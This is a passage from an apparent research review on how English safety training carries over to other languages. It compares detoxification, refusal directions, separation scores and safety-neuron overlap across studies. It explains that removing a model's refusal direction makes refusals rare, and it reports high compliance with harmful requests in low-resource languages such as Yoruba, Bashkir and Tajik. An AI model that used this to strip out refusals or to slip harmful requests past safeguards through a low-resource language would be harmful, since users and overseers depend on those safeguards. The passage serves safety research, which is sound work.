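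| Similarity of sentence representations | not significant | low to moderate in Gemma 2 9B, not found in the others |
| Share of Common Crawl | significant in one model | −0.6 to −0.4, except in the Aya models |

Toxicity fell further in languages with more text in Common Crawl, the public web archive, so the correlations with Common Crawl are negative. One of the correlations in Aya Expanse ran in the opposite direction from Gemma's. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the amount of pretraining data best explains the differences between languages.

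This is the most direct comparison of distance and data in any training experiment on safety, and it favours data. If data volume were only a stand-in for closeness to English, the three measures of similarity, which come from URIEL, should have predicted transfer too. But their non-significant results are weak evidence, because with only sixteen languages a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.5 to be significant. The 95% interval around −0.5 runs from roughly −0.8 to 0, and a true correlation of −0.3 with syntax would usually go undetected. The team also tested each property separately, so it didn't estimate the effect of distance with data held constant.

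The bias test is even weaker. With only eight languages, a correlation has to reach 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the team's three measures of bias gave conflicting results even before training.

The Aya models are an exception. Their developer deliberately trained them on 23 languages, including all but one of the sixteen in the toxicity test, so a language's share of the web is a poor guide to its share of their training data. Aya Expanse also received multilingual safety training. Web share did predict transfer for Llama and Gemma, which were trained on data closer to a general web crawl. We would expect this pattern if transfer depends on the text a model was trained on and web share is only a proxy for that text.

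Neplenbroek and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier retrieval result in most of their models, but they used a different test. Li and colleagues counted how often the right translation was the closest match. Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged the similarity between the activations for each language and those for English, without checking whether unrelated sentences were just as similar. A model that represents all sentences much alike would score high on that measure and poorly on retrieval, so the two results contradict each other less clearly than they seem to.

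### Dutch and Spanish

Two languages fit neither explanation well. Dutch is one of the closest relatives of English, but the English training reduced toxicity less in Dutch than in most other languages. Spanish is a more distant relative with a great deal of text, but the training reduced stereotyping in Spanish only slightly.

Neplenbroek and colleagues count Dutch among the lower-resource languages and suggest that models have seen less of it. That is true compared with German or French, but Dutch has more text on the web than Swedish, another Germanic language, to which the training transferred well. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Dutch was among the seven languages where toxicity fell most. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different models and partly because Li and colleagues measured the percentage fall in toxicity, while Neplenbroek and colleagues measured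 the absolute fall. Toxicity has less room to fall in absolute terms in a language where a model starts out less toxic.

Spanish did poorly on a test that compared pairs of stereotyped sentences, but on a separate multiple-choice test, the reduction in age stereotypes carried over strongly to both Spanish and Dutch. Because results can depend this much on the test, one exceptional language on one benchmark is weak evidence against distance or data as predictors of transfer.

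### From toxicity back to refusal

Detoxification may transfer for reasons that don't apply to refusal. If the same few neurons promote toxic words in many languages, training that suppresses them in English also suppresses them in the others. To refuse correctly, a model has to identify what the user is asking for and whether the answer would cause harm, which depends more on how well it understands the language.

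RefusEU measured both unsafe answers and toxic continuations in the same 8B models, though it trained them only on refusals. English-only training reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests by 97% in high-resource languages and 94% in low-resource ones. On one of the toxicity benchmarks, it reduced harmful continuations by 92% in high-resource languages, from 20.6% to 1.6%, and by 97% in low-resource ones, from 15.7% to 0.4%. Toxicity fell proportionally more in low-resource languages, the opposite of what Neplenbroek and colleagues found in Llama and Gemma. Replies in the wrong language may again explain the difference, because Neplenbroek and colleagues counted only continuations in the language of the opening text, while the RefusEU rates include replies in any language.

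## Evidence from the model's internal representation of refusal

Refusal training in English transferred to every language in the RefusEU experiments, which suggests that a model doesn't learn a separate refusal skill for each language. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, across languages. If harmful requests in every language produce one shared signal, distance from English could still matter, mainly by weakening that signal in some languages. Most of this work uses open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it provides little direct evidence about the large commercial models in the audits.

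### What a refusal direction is

To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations at one layer, usually near the end of the request. Then they average each set and subtract:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

To test whether this direction governs refusal, researchers add it to the model's activations or remove it. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals rare. The studies below use such interventions to test whether two languages rely on the same direction.

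Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two numbers shows how the comparison works.

| Language | Harmful average | Harmless average | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Swahili | (3, 6) | (1, 5) | (2, 1) |

The second number mostly reflects which language the model is reading, and subtracting removes most of it. Cosine similarity then compares the two directions:

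cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Here, the cosine similarity between the English and Swahili refusal directions is 8 / (4 × √5), or 0.89, where 1 means parallel and 0 means unrelated. But cosine similarity ignores length, and the Swahili direction is only half as long as the English one when measured along it (8/16). A harmful request in Swahili therefore produces a weaker signal of nearly the same kind.

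The silhouette score measures how cleanly the model separates harmful from harmless requests. For each request, a is the average distance to the others in its own group and b is the average distance to the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A harmful request at an average distance of 2 from other harmful requests and 6 from harmless ones scores 0.67. If the distances are 4 and 5, it scores 0.20. A language's score is the average over all requests.

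A refusal direction may not show whether the model recognises harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models have one direction for judging a request harmful and another for refusing it, and that in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them is about 0.1. Two languages could therefore share a refusal direction even if the model detects harm much better in one of them.

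### Near-parallel directions in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The resulting collection, PolyRefuse, covers seven language families and seven scripts. They found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions did about as well.

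The German direction did not work much better than the Thai one in European languages. This is good evidence against the idea that each language has its own refusal signal, shared only with related languages. It is weaker evidence against a gradual effect of distance, because the intervention pushed compliance to 0% almost everywhere, which would hide a gradient.

The exception was Yoruba, where adding the English refusal direction only reduced Gemma's compliance from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer among "safety-aligned" languages, meaning languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

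Separation was weaker outside English, as these silhouette scores show.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues attribute unsafe answers in other languages to this weaker separation. But their separation scores don't match either closeness to English or safety. German scores about the same as Chinese and Thai. Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, yet its separation score was higher in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba requests being tightly clustered, which raises the score even when the harmful and harmless requests are close together.

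The fourteen languages' compliance rates are more informative about distance than their geometry. The table groups the languages, and the European group is German, Dutch, French, Italian, Spanish, Polish and Russian, all related to English.

| Model | English | European | Arabic, Chinese, Thai | Japanese, Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 4% | 9% | 27% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 12% | 17% | 23% | 74% |
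| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 57% |

Data volume can explain the Yoruba column but not the Japanese one, since Japanese has more text on the web than Dutch or Polish. Llama complied with 25% of harmful requests in Japanese, 9% in Polish and 3% in Dutch. Safety training in those languages is unlikely to explain the differences, because none of the three is among the eight languages Meta lists as supported.

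This is some evidence that distance matters, contrary to the matched comparison described earlier, which didn't include Japanese. Japanese and Korean are also the only two of the fourteen languages that consistently put the verb last. But they differ from English in vocabulary, script and ancestry too, and two languages are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Compliance here means any reply that an automatic classifier didn't count as a refusal after translation back into English, so some of the gap may come from refusals that became unclear in translation.

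### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

PolyRefuse included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova added three more and repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B. The resource classes below come from Joshi and colleagues.

| Language | Family | Word order | Script | Class | Complied | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
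| English | Indo-European | SVO | Latin | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | Indo-European | SVO | Cyrillic | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | SVO | Latin | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | Turkic | SOV | Cyrillic | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | Indo-European | SOV | Cyrillic | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Bashkir and Tajik are the most useful pair for testing whether being related to English helps refusal training transfer. Both are in class 1, use Cyrillic and put the verb last, but Tajik, an Iranian language, is distantly related to English and Bashkir is not. If relatedness helped, the model should have refused more often in Tajik, but it refused 4 points less often. Harmful and harmless requests were slightly better separated in Tajik, but the difference is tiny compared with the gap between either language and Belarusian.

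Belarusian and Tajik are both Indo-European and both use Cyrillic, yet compliance differed by 67 points, so family and script can't explain the gap. Script doesn't explain the Yoruba result either, since Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, but did much worse than Belarusian. The *Minionese* result for Scottish Gaelic, another Indo-European language with little text, is consistent with this.

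The table is consistent with several explanations. Compliance rises with every step down in resource class, as we would expect if data volume matters most. Word order could also explain the results, because the two verb-final languages did worst, and we can't separate the effects of word order and resource class with these five languages.

A third possibility is that Belarusian benefits from its close relative Russian, which has a great deal of text. Tajik and its close relative Persian are largely mutually intelligible, but Persian uses the Arabic script. Perhaps a relative only helps when the two languages are spelled alike and so share word pieces. Or perhaps Persian, which has far less text than Russian, has too little to help. Giving the model the same Tajik requests in Persian script would be a simple test of whether spelling matters.

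The silhouette scores rank the languages in nearly the same order as refusal does, with only Bashkir and Tajik swapped. With five languages, a match at least this close, in the same or reverse order, would arise by chance about one time in 12. The scores also conflict with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues gave Yoruba 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, second only to English, but it scored 0.085 in Qwen2.5-14B. Both measurements used the same collection of requests, so the score seems to depend heavily on the model and layer.

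Ivanova also compared the directions themselves, and only the Belarusian one was close to parallel to the English one. At layer 30, where the English direction was strongest, the cosine between English and Bashkir was about −0.01. But the Bashkir direction resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at layers 20 to 25. So both languages seem to have a signal similar to the English one at a different depth in the network, which a comparison at a single layer can miss.

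The interventions had asymmetric effects. The Belarusian direction controlled refusal in English almost as well as the English direction, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English. Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Distance can't explain the asymmetry, just as it couldn't for English and Latvian in the RefusEU experiments.

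A simpler explanation is that the Bashkir and Tajik directions are poor measurements. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. If Ivanova kept this step, very few requests would have remained in languages where the model complies about 90% of the time.

Translation is the other weak point. Ivanova, who lacked native knowledge of the three languages, used machine translation, checked it through Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. As in MultiJail, mistranslations could have inflated the compliance rates. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24.7%, but a stricter measure that counted only harmful answers gave 16%. Because the study covers only one model and one related pair in class 1, it can reject a large protective effect of being Indo-European, but not a small one.

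### Recognising harm without refusing

Wang and colleagues think that models fail in other languages because they separate harmful from harmless requests poorly. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) dispute this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted them into MultiJail's three tiers by share of Common Crawl. On average, the three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

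They then computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its activation lay along that direction. Within most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses.

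The invented example at the start of this section shows how this can happen. Suppose the model refuses when the first number is above 4. The average harmful request scores 5 in English and gets a refusal, but it scores 3 in Swahili and gets an answer. That is still 2 more than the average harmless request in Swahili, so the first number still separates harmful requests from harmless ones on average.

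Aziz and colleagues could correct much of this by finding a better cut-off for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, often with only one or two labelled examples per class in a low-resource language. In Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked about as well in the other five as in that language itself. The six languages (Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala) come from five families, so the downward shift seems to be common to low-resource languages, whatever their family. In Llama, examples transferred much less well between languages.

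The resource tiers confound the amount of data with distance from English. Eight of the ten high-resource languages are Indo-European, compared with three of the seven medium-resource languages and only Sinhala among the six low-resource ones. Comparing tiers therefore also means comparing language families, and Aziz and colleagues didn't try to separate the two.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar split between detecting harm and refusing, in a comparison of English with Indian languages. The model detected harm in its middle layers, where its representations of different languages overlapped. A classifier's accuracy at identifying a request's language fell from 99.6% in the first layer to 40% in the eleventh, where guessing would give 17%. The model produced the refusal in much later layers, using a direction almost unrelated to the one for detecting harm.

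The harm signal was about 1.5 times as strong in English as in the Indian languages, which all had similar signal strengths. This suggests a gap between English and other languages more than a steady decline with distance, though the result comes from a single model.

### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also rewrote them to suit local usage. The table shows the share of the English direction that the corrected translations recovered at layer 16. This share is calculated as in the invented example, where it was 50%. A negative value means the signal pointed slightly the other way.

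| Language | Family | Script | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | Niger-Congo | Latin | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Latin | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Hausa | Afro-Asiatic | Latin | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | Ge'ez | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and the locally phrased questions gave much the same result. None of the four languages is related to English, so the study can't test whether ancestry helps. Hausa uses the Latin script and Amharic doesn't, but both recovered practically nothing. Twi and Swahili belong to the same family, but in two of the three models Twi's result was positive and Swahili's was negative, even though Twi probably has the least text of the four languages.

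The order of these results doesn't follow any property of the languages, partly because most values are so close to zero that the order may be noise. The only large value is for Swahili in Llama, and it doesn't reflect a general property of Swahili. Native speakers who read the answers also judged that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, so the value probably reflects something real about Llama, perhaps its training data.

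Differences in method partly explain why Wang and colleagues found near-parallel directions while Oppong and colleagues found almost no similarity. Wang and colleagues subtracted translations of the same harmless requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless text from different sources, including English and Twi parallel sentences for Twi and a collection of instructions for Swahili and Hausa. Their directions therefore also contain the difference between kinds of text, which would lower the similarity to English even if the model treated harm identically in every language.

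Relying on layer 16 is another problem, because Bashkir and Tajik resembled English at other depths. Amharic poses a further problem, because the models split its script into so many pieces that some answers were not real words. Oppong and colleagues say their evidence is correlational and that they can't fully separate a failure to refuse from a general failure to process the language.

### Overlap between safety neurons

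Other researchers look for individual units in the network, called safety neurons, that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. They find these neurons separately for each language and compare the lists, often using the Jaccard index, the same measure used earlier for the overlap between word pieces.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, compared safety neurons across English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. High-resource languages shared more safety neurons with one another than low-resource languages did with them or with each other.

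English and Bengali are the only related languages among the eight, so this set could hardly have revealed a family pattern, but Bengali had the highest unsafe response rate despite being related to English. Averaged over the seven small Llama and Qwen models that Liang and colleagues tested, the rate was 51% in Bengali, 30% in Japanese and Hebrew, and between 18% and 24% in the other five languages, including English. Far more text exists in Japanese than in Thai, Indonesian or Vietnamese, so data volume alone doesn't explain its higher rate. Bengali and Japanese are the two verb-final languages in the set. Together with Wang and colleagues' results, this makes word order harder to dismiss than Welo Data's null result suggests, although both studies include Japanese and test models from overlapping families.

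Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, counted the safety neurons that each of six languages shared with English in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Languages with fewer shared neurons had higher unsafe response rates. Disabling the shared neurons raised those rates by 6 to 12 points on average, while disabling randomly chosen neurons raised them by at most 1.4, so the shared neurons contribute to refusal. The six languages include Afrikaans, which is a good test of closeness to English because it is Germanic but has much less text than German. But Zhang, Xie and colleagues didn't compare the neuron counts with ancestry or data volume.

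The clearest evidence that relatedness between languages matters comes from models that process images as well as text. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that safety neurons overlap by about 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, but only by 30% to 40% between Chinese and the Indo-European languages. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chinese text is plentiful. But Chinese is the only unrelated language in the comparison, and its script and vocabulary differ too, so any of these differences could be the cause.

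*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) is evidence against an effect of distance from English. It compares safety features (recurring patterns in a model's activations) across languages in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In Qwen, the languages that shared the most safety features were Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, which belong to five families and use four scripts. In the late layers of all three models, English shared the least with the other languages, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.13. If distance from English determined which features languages share, the languages closest to English should have overlapped with it more than this.

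These measurements disagree partly because each team defines a safety neuron or feature differently and searches a different part of the network. Overlap is also tied to refusal by the way it is measured. If a model hardly reacts to harmful requests in Yoruba, researchers will find few safety neurons for that language, and the overlap with English will be small whatever caused the weak reaction. Either language distance or data volume could plausibly act through overlap, as through bilingual sentence retrieval in the detoxification experiments, and both affected the similarity between separately trained models. To separate their effects, researchers would have to count safety neurons in one model as they add text in a single language, then repeat this for a related and an unrelated language.
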